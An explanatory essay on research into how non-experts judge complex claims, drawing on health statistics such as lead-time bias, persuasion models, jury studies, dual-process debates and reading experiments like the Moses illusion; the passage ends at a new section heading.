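# Can Non-Experts Check Complex Claims? What Research on Human Judgment Shows

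## What does checking a complex output require?

People often have to judge claims they could not have worked out themselves. Jurors weigh forensic testimony, patients read treatment advice, and a growing number of people ask AI systems questions they cannot answer on their own. Psychologists have studied such judgments for decades through research on reading, reasoning, persuasion and how people judge one another. Each of these fields covers a different part of checking a claim.

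Suppose a 60-year-old man reads a two-page leaflet about the PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer. Its author correctly describes what the prostate is, how the test works and what doctors do after a positive result. The author then reports that 82% of men with prostate cancer in the United States, where doctors test widely, are alive five years after diagnosis, compared with 44% in England, where doctors test much less. The author concludes from these figures that the test saves lives.

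The leaflet is invented, but its figures are real. Rudy Giuliani quoted them in a 2007 campaign advertisement as proof that American health care was better. In *Knowing Your Chances*, Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues explain why they don't prove this. If a group of Englishmen see a doctor about their symptoms at 67, are diagnosed with cancer and die at 70, their five-year survival rate is 0%, because none of them lives five years past diagnosis. If a screening programme finds the same cancers when the men are 60 and they still die at 70, the rate is 100%. Statisticians call this increase in the survival rate, which occurs even though nobody lives longer, lead-time bias.

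Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms. If 440 of 1,000 men with progressive cancer live five years, the survival rate is 44%. If screening also finds 2,000 men with harmless cancers, 2,440 of 3,000 survive, or 81%, but the number of deaths is the same. When Gigerenzer and colleagues compared death rates, they found about 26 prostate cancer deaths per 100,000 men in America and 27 in Britain. The test might still save some lives, but survival rates can't show whether it does, and the leaflet's one wrong step is to use them as evidence that it does.

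The man with the leaflet is a non-expert, meaning that he lacks the training to produce, or independently establish, the answer he is judging. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the subject. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) reports asking 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. The figures he gave them implied about 9%, but 60% of the gynaecologists answered 80% to 90%. Most of these experts on breast cancer were non-experts on this arithmetic.

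The leaflet is a complex output, meaning a claim, explanation, argument or document whose correctness depends on many parts and on knowledge the reader may not have. Checking it means deciding whether it is correct, which is different from writing it or liking it. People easily confuse checking with liking. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how researchers use human raters to grade AI-written text, warns that user satisfaction may be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seems but not of its factual accuracy.

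### The steps of checking

To check the leaflet, the reader has to understand its parts, notice errors, see whether the conclusion follows, combine the evidence and decide.

Even understanding a claim takes some knowledge. For example, five-year survival is the share of diagnosed patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. A reader who thinks it means the chance of never dying of the disease has misunderstood the central term, and being careful in the later steps of checking will not help him much.

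Readers notice some errors without deciding to look for them. Reading researchers call this validation, which *The Role of Source Credibility in the Validation of Text Information* (Wertgen, 2022) describes as a passive, evaluative process that accompanies ordinary comprehension. Most readers would notice if a leaflet said the prostate was in the neck. But validation relies on what the reader remembers, and a man who has never heard of lead time knows nothing that would conflict with the survival figures. According to *More than true or false*, a study of how readers process claims about disputed scientific issues, intuitive judgments of truth may draw on how often statements are true in general, how easily a text reads and how well it fits what the reader remembers. These cues are usually sensible guides, but a smoothly written leaflet with a single bad inference would pass on all of them.

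A reader can also believe each premise and still misjudge whether the conclusion follows. Avoiding this mistake depends partly on distinguishing explanation from evidence. For example, the fact that early detection gives doctors more time to treat a disease explains how screening could save lives, but it isn't evidence that screening does. According to *How do People Know?*, an article on how people's understanding of knowledge develops, young children have difficulty telling the two apart, and few adults fully understand what each can and cannot do in an argument.

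The checker also has to weigh the findings against each other. Gigerenzer and colleagues estimate that mammography prevents about one breast cancer death per 1,000 women in their fifties over roughly 13 years, reducing deaths from five to four. But half of women without cancer can expect at least one false alarm in ten years of annual screening. A woman may understand both numbers and still have no obvious way to combine them into one verdict. She then has to decide whether to accept the advice, reject it, or wait and ask someone. How much doubt she should tolerate depends on how serious a mistake would be for her.

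Experiments usually test only one of these steps, so it is easy to read too much into a good result. A reader with an independent 80% chance of completing each step would complete all five about a third of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same knowledge helps at several steps, so this figure only illustrates how modest failure rates compound.

These steps all concern the content, but the reader could instead check who printed the leaflet. König and Jucks (2019), in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, call using one's own knowledge to judge a claim first-hand evaluation, and judging the person or body behind it second-hand evaluation. Non-experts often have to rely on the source because they lack the knowledge to judge the claim, though choosing whom to trust is also difficult. Bielik and Krell (2025), in *Third-hand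 evaluation of science-related information*, want science teachers to also teach readers to examine their own biases. Their position paper is more a proposal for teaching than a finding about how people judge.

### When is checking easier than producing?

Someone who cannot produce an answer may still be able to check one. The standard example is sudoku. Filling in a hard grid may take an hour of trial and error. Bonato points out in *The P vs NP problem* that checking a finished grid only requires scanning the rows, columns and boxes to confirm that each holds the digits 1 to 9 once. A child who could never have solved the puzzle can make these 27 checks. Wei gives crosswords as another example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*.

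Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. They write P for the problems that computers can solve efficiently and NP for the problems whose solutions computers can verify efficiently. Everything in P is also in NP because finding a solution is a valid way to verify it, as Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains. Nobody has proved that NP contains any other problems, so the asymmetry between solving and verifying might not exist, though in practice it appears to. Scientific American gives the example of an author who cannot find a route for a world book tour that stays within budget. When her agent sends one, she confirms that it visits every city and adds up the fares.

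Someone checking a Sudoku grid or a flight route knows all the rules, can inspect the parts one by one, and needs no outside information. None of this is true of a medical leaflet. Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist of judgment, distinguished coherence (whether the parts of a judgment are consistent with each other) from correspondence (whether the judgment matches the world). Polonioli (2025), in *Moving LLM evaluation forward*, applies these terms to AI systems. A careful non-expert can test much of a document's coherence from the page alone, but needs outside knowledge to test its correspondence. Checking coherence won't reveal a false premise that agrees with the rest of the document.

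Omissions are even harder to check, because there is nothing on the page to inspect. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a real leaflet on hormone replacement therapy. Women read that the treatment protected against colorectal cancer "by up to more than 50 percent", while the risk of breast cancer might rise by 0.6 percent, or six in 1,000. The 50 percent was a share of a small number, amounting to fewer than six cases in 1,000, so the treatment caused more cancers than it prevented. Of 80 women who read the leaflet, 60 concluded the opposite. Both figures could be accurate, but the leaflet left out how many women get colorectal cancer without treatment. To notice that omission, a reader must already know what a full account would contain, which takes nearly as much knowledge as writing one.

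How hard an answer is to check also depends on what comes with it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who receives only the product may find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Supplying the factors makes this much easier. Explanations help people recognize errors in a similar way. Most readers can follow the lead-time argument once somebody lays it out, even if they would never have thought of it. Confirming that a particular step is wrong is far easier than confirming that every step is right, which is what a non-expert alone with a document has to do.

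### People as economical thinkers

Going through every step takes time and effort, and an influential view in psychology holds that people use both sparingly. The view comes from social cognition, the study of how people think about themselves and others. Fiske and Taylor (2020), in *Social Cognition evolves*, recall that their 1984 textbook described the ordinary person as a "cognitive miser" who takes shortcuts to save limited mental capacity. In one of the experiments behind the phrase, observers watched the same two-person conversation from different seats and thought the speaker they were facing had influenced it more. In another, people remembered that a woman had made a comment but not which woman.

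Even in Fiske's dissertation, people were selective about effort rather than simply lazy. They looked longer at photographs of unfriendly or extreme behaviour, where there was more to learn, and gave them more weight. Fiske and Taylor later replaced the "cognitive miser" with the "motivated tactician", who takes shortcuts or thinks carefully depending on the purpose. These studies are about impressions of people, so they don't establish whether readers save effort in the same way on a technical document.

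These shortcuts are called heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule of judgment that uses part of the available information, such as "believe a leaflet that comes from a hospital". Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and resources settle for decisions that are good enough, an idea known as bounded rationality. Polonioli notes that researchers who score judgments by logical consistency tend to conclude that people reason poorly, while those who score them against real outcomes often find that heuristics work well.

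A cue is a feature, such as length, confidence or credentials, that a reader uses as a sign of quality without examining the content. König and Jucks showed 270 German students a forum post about brain imaging. Everyone read the same facts, but half of the students read a version with added phrases about how fascinating and groundbreaking the topic was. Those students rated the information as less credible and its author as less knowledgeable and more manipulative, which was the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. They may have been right to distrust the promotional tone, but it changed their judgment of information that was otherwise the same. The study did not compare a sound text with a flawed one, so it shows how the wording affected trust but not how well the students could have caught a mistake.

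Readers also use schemas, which are stored outlines of what usually happens in a familiar kind of situation or text, to interpret new information and fill in gaps. Someone who has read many health leaflets expects a new one to describe a disease, a test, a benefit and a recommendation. If the leaflet doesn't fully establish the benefit, the reader may assume it because they expect it to be there.

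Dual-process theories divide thinking into fast, effortless processes and slow, effortful ones. Fiske's model of how people form impressions is one of them. In this model, a customer puts a cashier into a familiar category and looks no further if the fit is good enough. If the fit is poor, or the cashier turns out to be a friend of a friend, the customer pays attention to the individual. Theories differ on what prompts someone reading an argument to switch from fast to slow thinking.

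### How to score a checker

Researchers need two numbers to score a checker, because the share of verdicts that are right is a poor measure. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that the checker marks as flawed, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the checker marks as flawed.

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are flawed. Someone who accepts them all without reading them is right 90 times but catches none of the flawed ones. A checker with a 60% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate finds 6 of the 10 flawed outputs and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. She is right 87 times, so her overall accuracy is lower than that of the person who read nothing.

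| Checker | Flawed outputs caught (of 10) | Sound outputs flagged (of 90) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 60% catch rate, 10% false alarm rate | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| Flags 15 outputs at random (average) | 1.5 | 13.5 | 78 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 10 |

A person who flags every output catches every flaw but also flags every sound output, so neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other. Someone who flags as many outputs as the real checker, but at random, catches a quarter as many flaws, and that difference is a fair measure of the checker's skill.

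If *p* is the share of flawed outputs, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the checker's accuracy is *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), while accepting everything gives an accuracy of 1 − *p*. With the rates above, the checker is more accurate than someone who accepts everything once more than one output in seven is flawed. If half are flawed, she is right 75% of the time with the same skill, compared with 50% for the person who accepts everything. Even with only ten flawed outputs, her checking reduces total harm if a missed flaw does more than one and a half times the harm of a false alarm, because she catches six flaws and raises nine false alarms.

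Her flags also need careful interpretation. Of the 15 she raises, six are correct, so a flagged output is more likely to be sound than flawed. The gynaecologists had trouble with the same arithmetic. In the problem Gigerenzer gave them, 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but also comes back positive for 9% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and nine of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy women, so only nine of about 98 positives are real. After one session of practising with numbers of women instead of percentages, 87% of the doctors could do the calculation.

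Agreement between checkers cannot replace these rates. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that raters may consistently prefer longer answers, even when length has nothing to do with correctness.

Another measure is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Of the verdicts that a well-calibrated person gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Calibration matters because a reader who knows that he doesn't understand a claim can ask for help. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, the longer review behind the magazine article by Gigerenzer and colleagues, describes doctors, patients, journalists and politicians who draw wrong conclusions from medical numbers without noticing. But good calibration doesn't prove skill. If 90 of 100 outputs are correct, someone who accepts them all with 90% confidence is perfectly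 calibrated but misses all 10 errors.

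## When do people weigh the content, and when do they go by cues?

A man reading a leaflet about a screening test can examine its figures or go by a cue such as who printed it. Social psychologists began to study when people do each because their experiments on persuasion kept contradicting one another. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) recall in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that an expert source made a message more convincing in some experiments, made no difference in others and sometimes backfired. They and the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken proposed similar theories to explain this. In both, people weigh the content of a message only if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely mostly on cues. Non-experts who care a great deal about the answer may therefore still rely on cues because they lack the ability to weigh the content.

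Most of the experiments behind these theories measure how far people's attitudes move towards a message, not whether people can tell a sound message from a flawed one.

### Petty and Cacioppo's model

Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the arguments in a message using what one already knows about the subject. Suppose a woman hears a proposal to reform the tax system. If the reform would affect her and she knows something about taxes, she is likely to think through the arguments. Her attitude then depends on whether her thoughts about them are mostly favourable or unfavourable. If she remembers those thoughts, the new attitude tends to last, to survive counterarguments and to predict what she does. Petty and Cacioppo call this process the central route.

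If she doesn't care about the reform, can't follow it or is distracted, she may still change her mind because of a cue, such as a long list of arguments or the fact that an economist she trusts proposed the reform. Petty and Cacioppo call this the peripheral route, and attitudes formed this way tend to fade sooner. If there is no cue either, she keeps her original view. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and cues matter more as people scrutinize the arguments less.

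Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the difference with two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and answers by relating each question to what he knows. The other hasn't, so he reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "c" has already come up twice. He may be thinking hard, but none of his thoughts are about the subject. Similarly, a non-expert who wants to scrutinize a message but lacks the ability may have to rely on a cue such as the source's credibility.

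### The comprehensive exam experiment

In one of the first tests of this idea, Chaiken (1980) had students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or disparaged undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a policy change. Students who expected to discuss the same issue later found six arguments more persuasive than two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different issue found the likeable administrator more persuasive, but the number of arguments did not affect them.

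But the number of arguments is also a cue, because a student can notice that there are many without thinking about any of them. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, therefore kept the number at eight and varied the quality.

The researchers played 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a recorded report arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. They told half of the students that the change would start the following year, and the other half that it would start in ten years, too late to affect them. The report had a strong version, which cited statistics such as achievement scores that had recovered at universities with the exam, and a weak version, which relied on opinion and anecdote, including a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and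 now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers attributed the report either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

The table shows the students' average attitudes toward the exam in standard scores, where one unit is roughly one standard deviation. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| When the policy would start | Strong arguments, commission | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, commission | Weak arguments, school class |
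|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments beat weak ones by an average of 1.1 units, while the commission beat the school class by only 0.1. Among the other students, the gap between strong and weak arguments fell to 0.3, and the gap between the sources rose to 0.7. Petty and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the evidence for part of it is thin. Only about 18 students heard each version, and the finding that the source mattered more to uninvolved students barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

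The bigger problem for someone interested in checking is that Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments by testing a larger set on other students and keeping those that produced mostly favourable thoughts. Their experiment therefore shows that involved students respond differently to arguments that students find convincing and arguments that they don't, but it can't show whether they would notice that a convincing argument is wrong. The survival rates in the prostate leaflet are statistics, like the evidence in the strong version. A man who thought hard about them without knowing about lead time might well end up more convinced.

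The students also used the arguments to judge the source. On an 11-point scale, those who heard strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6, compared with 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. The difference was smaller between students who were told the author was the commission (6.8) and those who were told it was the school class (5.7). So a reader who says he trusts a document because its author is competent may have inferred the competence from the document.

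### Chaiken's confidence threshold

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model distinguishes two ways of processing information. Systematic processing means trying thoroughly to understand the available information. Heuristic processing means applying simple rules, such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength". Some people who rate AI-written answers may be applying the second rule. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain when people move from one kind of processing to the other and when they stop processing.

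A person making a judgment has some level of confidence already and a level they would like to have, which Chaiken calls the sufficiency threshold. People prefer less effort to more, so they try the simple rules first and stop if these bring them up to the threshold. Otherwise they examine the content, if they are able to, until they reach it.

For example, suppose someone picks up a leaflet about a medical test. He starts out 50% sure that the test is worth having and wants to be 80% sure before he books it. If seeing a hospital's name on the leaflet makes him 85% sure, he has no reason to study the text. If it makes him only 65% sure, he reads on. After a death in the family he might want to be 95% sure, so the hospital's name would no longer be enough.

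Maheswaran and Chaiken tested this part of the theory in 1991. People who thought their task was important examined the content closely whether or not it agreed with the cue. People who thought it was unimportant did so only when the content and the cue clashed. When the two agreed, they relied mostly on the simple rule. This makes errors in documents from good sources harder to catch, since a casual reader of a respected hospital's leaflet may find nothing that prompts him to look closely.

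The threshold also depends on how confident readers feel. Anything that makes them feel sure can end their search, even if it has no bearing on the truth. Text that is easy to read may do this as well as a proof.

Wanting to be right doesn't remove the influence of the source either. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave people a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Some believed it came from Consumer Reports, an independent product-testing magazine, and others from a promotional pamphlet by the discount store Kmart. The description contained strong arguments, weak arguments or an ambiguous mixture. To make the task seem important, the researchers told some participants that only a few people were taking part, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight and that the machine would go on sale in their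 area. They told the rest the opposite.

Participants who thought the task was unimportant went by the source, whatever the arguments were. Those who thought it was important went by the arguments when these were clearly strong or weak and the source suggested the opposite. When the source and the arguments agreed, both had an effect. When the description was ambiguous, they still relied partly on the source, which also affected how they thought about the arguments. Those who believed the text came from Consumer Reports had more favourable thoughts about it than those who believed it came from a Kmart pamphlet.

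The ambiguous description most resembles a non-expert's situation, because a technical document is often ambiguous to a reader who can't judge its claims. If he tries harder, he may only produce more thoughts in the direction the source suggested, and he'll feel that he has examined the evidence. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say their model allows this interplay, whereas the two routes exclude each other in Petty and Cacioppo's. The difference looks smaller in Petty and Cacioppo's own account, since they describe a continuum and accept that a person's initial attitude can bias careful thinking.

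Motivation can also make people better at using cues. In an experiment by Darke and colleagues that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, students learned of a poll of either 10 or 1,000 fellow students, in which 80% either supported or opposed comprehensive exams. Students who expected the policy to affect them gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others gave both polls the same weight. Students could do this without knowing anything about exam policy, as long as they knew that a poll of ten people is unreliable.

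But people who think more aren't always more open-minded. Chen and colleagues told participants that they would discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should report election returns while the polls are still open, and told them the partner's opinion. Before reading a balanced essay on the issue, some participants read stories about getting along with people and others read stories about finding the right answer. The two groups listed about the same number of relevant thoughts, but the group that had read about getting along moved much closer to the partner's opinion. Someone who sees only how much effort a checker made can't tell whether the checker was trying to find the right answer or to get along.

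Having little prior knowledge may help people think evenhandedly. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, describes earlier results on personal stakes and unbiased thinking as "somewhat unstable". It proposes that a personal stake makes people think evenhandedly only if they have few organized beliefs about the topic, and reports some support for this from two experiments. A non-expert with no position to defend may be fairer than a well-informed partisan, but he still lacks expert knowledge.

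### Jurors and technical testimony

Jurors usually want to reach the right verdict, so they are a good group for studying people who are motivated to weigh the content but lack the ability. For *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) recruited 54 people near Princeton, New Jersey, to act as jurors. Their median age was 48, and a third had served on real juries. They watched a one-hour video of an invented trial in which a man claimed that workplace exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer.

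In one experiment, a biochemist testified that PCBs could have caused the illness. In one version he said that they had caused liver disease in several kinds of animal, and in the other he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The researchers also varied his credentials. He had either degrees from famous universities, a post at a similar institution and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges, a post at a large state university and far fewer articles. The defence's expert always had excellent credentials and spoke technically.

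| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors | Verdicts for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical language, impressive credentials | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 12 | 83% | 70% |

When the biochemist used technical language, jurors found him much more convincing if he had impressive credentials. When he spoke plainly, impressive credentials didn't help. Jurors found him less convincing with them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This fits both persuasion theories. The jurors couldn't easily assess the technical testimony, so they relied on his credentials.

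The study is small, and one of its statistics looks wrong. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but with 12 and 16 jurors, the test they name gives about .18. A difference this large would therefore often arise by chance. The jurors' probability estimates are better evidence, because they show the combined effect of language and credentials much more clearly (p < .001).

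It's also unclear why the credentials mattered. People in a pilot study rated the technical version harder to understand, but the jurors averaged about 7 out of 10 on a true-or-false test of the testimony, and there was no detectable difference between the groups. They may have remembered what the expert said without being able to judge it. Neither theory easily explains why the impressive expert was so much more convincing when he used jargon than when he used plain words. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the credentials and the jargon may have worked together as a cue.

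Both versions of the testimony were equally sound, so the jurors' verdicts can't be scored as mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show how often jurors catch errors. A person who can't follow an argument also has some reason to prefer the better-qualified expert. The jurors gave their verdicts alone, without deliberation or cross-examination. These might help in a real trial, but according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes enable jurors to see flaws in research. The same article describes judges and lawyers as poor evaluators of expert evidence too.

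### How well have the findings held up?

The best-documented replication dispute concerns a personality trait called need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that the quality of an argument made more difference to people high in this trait. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this result because those people should be more motivated to examine arguments.

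Researchers at many universities tried to reproduce the result with 2,365 participants as part of Many Labs 3, a project that repeated a set of earlier studies. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, reports that people found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones. This difference accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers, but it was not reliably larger among people who enjoy thinking.

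Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication differed from the original study in ways that earlier research suggested would matter. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested this in 2017 by comparing the Many Labs procedure with a revised one. They found the predicted effect only with the revised procedure.

Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. The effect appeared with the revised procedure but was much smaller than Luttrell and his co-authors had estimated. It accounted for between 2% and 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Ebersole and colleagues also could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one (p = .135). They still recommend using the revised procedure in future studies, with large samples.

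So the effect is probably real and small, and the explanation for the original failure is unproven. An experiment needs a little over 300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and the 1981 study of comprehensive exams had 145. Personal relevance may well matter more than a personality trait, so the need-for-cognition results don't refute that study. But they give reason to doubt that readers switch from cues to content as cleanly as its averages suggest.

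### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

Some psychologists accept the experimental results but reject the division into two processes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose a single process, which they call the unimodel. In their view, a credential and an argument are both evidence. "She is a professor, and professors are usually right" has the same form as "scores went up, and a policy that raises scores is good". Credentials and arguments seem to work differently because experimenters usually describe the source in a line or two and then present a long message. Kruglanski and Thompson report that when they made the information about the source long and complicated, involved readers used it more than other readers did.

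The comprehensive exam experiment fits this criticism. A student could take in the name of the commission at once but had to listen to eight arguments to judge their quality. Perhaps involved students were more willing to use difficult information of any kind. Stiff's dissertation, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, reviews the evidence statistically and also rejects the two-route account. He prefers a model by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which the capacity for attention is elastic, so a person can attend more to one thing without necessarily attending less to another.

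Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) attack dual-process theories more broadly in *The Mythical Number Two*. Dual-process theorists had often described one type of thinking as unconscious, unintentional, effortless and uncontrollable, and the other as the reverse. Melnikoff and Bargh object that nobody has shown that these features go together, and that in many cases they don't. A skilled typist, for instance, types on purpose but with little effort. If the features vary independently, they can combine in many ways, and there is no reason to sort thinking into exactly two types.

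Evans and Stanovich had already offered a narrower definition in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They count thinking as the slow type if it depends on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and lets them reason about hypothetical situations. The two types often differ in speed and consciousness, but those differences don't define them. Evans and Stanovich also reject the idea that fast thinking always causes errors and slow thinking always corrects them. The typist is not a counterexample to this definition, but the definition predicts less, because a reader can use working memory to assess either the argument or the author's CV.

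Two-response experiments test the popular view that people start with a wrong intuition and then correct it by reflection. In a typical problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Bago and De Neys had participants answer reasoning problems twice. Participants first had to answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little working memory for deliberation. They then answered again, taking as long as they liked.

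Most people who were right on the second attempt had also been right on the first. Many others gave the same wrong answer twice. Reflection did correct some answers, but less often than people commonly believe.

In *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking*, De Neys (2023) revised the theory to fit these results. He proposes that a problem can call up several intuitions at once, including the correct one. If one is much stronger than the others, the person feels sure and gives that answer. If two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and, once the uncertainty is high enough, deliberates until it drops again. This resembles Chaiken's threshold, although she was explaining persuasion and De Neys is explaining how people solve logic problems.

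### Checking without the strict division

How many kinds of thinking there are matters little for checking claims. Chaiken's theory, the unimodel and De Neys's revision are all compatible with the view that people use evidence they find easy to use, make more effort when they have a reason to, and can't make up for missing knowledge with effort. So telling non-experts to be careful will help most when they can already judge the content, such as the size of a poll. When they can't, rewriting the content so that they can follow it may help more, and the jury study offers tentative support for this.

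The two-response results are encouraging about ordinary people's intuitions, but they probably don't extend to unfamiliar subjects. The problems involve simple arithmetic, logic and proportions, which most adults have practised since school. That practice could explain why the right answer comes to mind quickly, but few patients have had any practice with survival statistics.

De Neys's model also suggests why a well-motivated reader might never start to doubt the prostate leaflet. In the model, deliberation begins when intuitions compete. A man who has never heard of lead time has only one intuition, that the test saves lives, so he is confident enough to keep reading without deliberating.

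## Why do readers miss errors in fluent text?

Unlike the man with the prostate leaflet, readers often know enough to catch a mistake and still miss it, sometimes while they are looking for one. The explanation starts with how people make sense of a text.

### How a schema fills the gaps

In 1972 the psychologists Bransford and Johnson read people a passage about washing clothes. In the version on the teaching site Psychology Rocks, *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, the procedure is "actually quite simple" and begins with arranging things into groups, though one pile may be enough. Every word is familiar, but it is very hard to tell what the passage is about without being told. People who were told the topic beforehand remembered about 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas, compared with 2.8 for people who were never told. Being told just after hearing the passage didn't help (2.7). A schema for laundry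 therefore helps while people are taking the text in, because it lets them work out what the "things" and the "pile" are.

A reader's background can supply the schema for interpreting a text without the reader noticing. *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension* describes an experiment with two ambiguous passages. One could be about a wrestling match or a prison break, and the other about a card game or a woodwind quartet. Physical education students usually took the passages to be about wrestling and cards, while music students usually took them to be about a prison break and a quartet. Most of the students said no other reading had occurred to them, though more people noticed a second reading when researchers repeated the study.

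A schema also affects what people remember. *Background Knowledge and Comprehension* summarizes a 1974 experiment in which people read an ambiguous text as a story about either a peace march or a spaceship landing. They tended to recall the statements that fit the theme they had been given.

Nobody could read at normal speed without filling gaps this way, but as a result readers may give little attention to a wrong detail if it fits the general picture.

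### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that Noah built the Ark. Erickson and Mattson documented this mistake in 1981, and psychologists now call it the Moses illusion. In their first experiment, participants missed the error in about 52% of such questions, although the researchers checked that participants knew the correct facts. The experiment used only four of these questions, so the figure is rough.

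Erickson and Mattson tested whether people overlook the name because they are focused on finding a number. They turned the questions into statements for people to judge as true or false. The error rate was lower, at about 27%, but the illusion persisted.

The best-supported explanation is that readers check a sentence in two passes. They first compare it roughly with what they remember, and they inspect a word closely only if that comparison turns up a mismatch. Readers often miss the error when a question about Noah's ark names Moses instead, because both are Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. If the question names Nixon, they notice. But the resemblance can be superficial. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accepted a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon, despite knowing that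 he was a jazz musician.

Readers can therefore know the right answer and still miss an error, because something also has to bring the answer to mind. This is probably a problem in technical documents, where the wrong term is often closely related to the right one. For example, survival rates and death rates are both figures about dying of cancer. Someone who learned the difference last month could still fail to notice when a sentence uses the wrong one.

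### Contradictions on the same page

To catch the Moses error, a reader has to remember something that isn't in the question. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein removed this difficulty in *The illusion of knowing* (1982) by using texts that contradicted themselves. They gave 94 psychology students short texts on the Black Death, inflation and politics in the media, and asked them to look for contradictions. An experimenter had already taken the students through a practice text and explained its contradictions. The students could see the whole text and take as long as they liked.

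In two of the three texts that each student read, the last two sentences contradicted each other. For example, the text on politics said that voters' confusion caused "erratic changes" in their opinions, and then said that the same confusion kept those opinions stable.

Glenberg and colleagues had some students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while others read two introductory paragraphs first. They also worded the final sentence either as if the reader already knew about the stability ("may explain this stability") or as if it were a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). Afterwards the students rated their understanding of the text on a four-point scale. The last column of the table gives the share who missed the contradiction and still rated their understanding at three or four.

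| Text | Caught the contradiction | Missed it but felt they understood |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, worded as known | 89% | 6% |
| One paragraph, worded as new | 68% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, worded as known | 64% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, worded as new | 38% | 51% |

According to Glenberg and colleagues, the wording matters because "this stability" sends readers back to find out which stability the author means, and they find erratic change. A new conclusion gives them no reason to look back, so they add it to what they have read. The introductory paragraphs may have made the error harder to notice by giving students more ideas to connect the last sentence to, or by making them tired or less attentive.

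The students' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether they had missed a contradiction. Of those who caught one, 80% rated their understanding at three or four, but so did 68% of those who missed one. In an earlier pilot study, one sentence contradicted something that readers had to infer from a 1,600-word text. None of the readers noticed the contradiction, and 95% were confident that they had understood the passage.

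These students checked a document's coherence well in a single paragraph but much less well in three, even though this should be one of the things a careful non-expert does best. Most real documents are longer than three paragraphs, and nobody warns the reader that there is a contradiction to find.

In Otero and Kintsch's *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, readers who missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two conflicting statements, or neither. Others recalled both and explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch could reproduce these results in a computer model of reading by making the simulated reader hold too strongly to its overall interpretation or its earlier beliefs. If they are right, a reader can process each sentence normally and still miss a contradiction because he gives too much weight to the interpretation he has already formed.

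### Repetition and the feeling of truth

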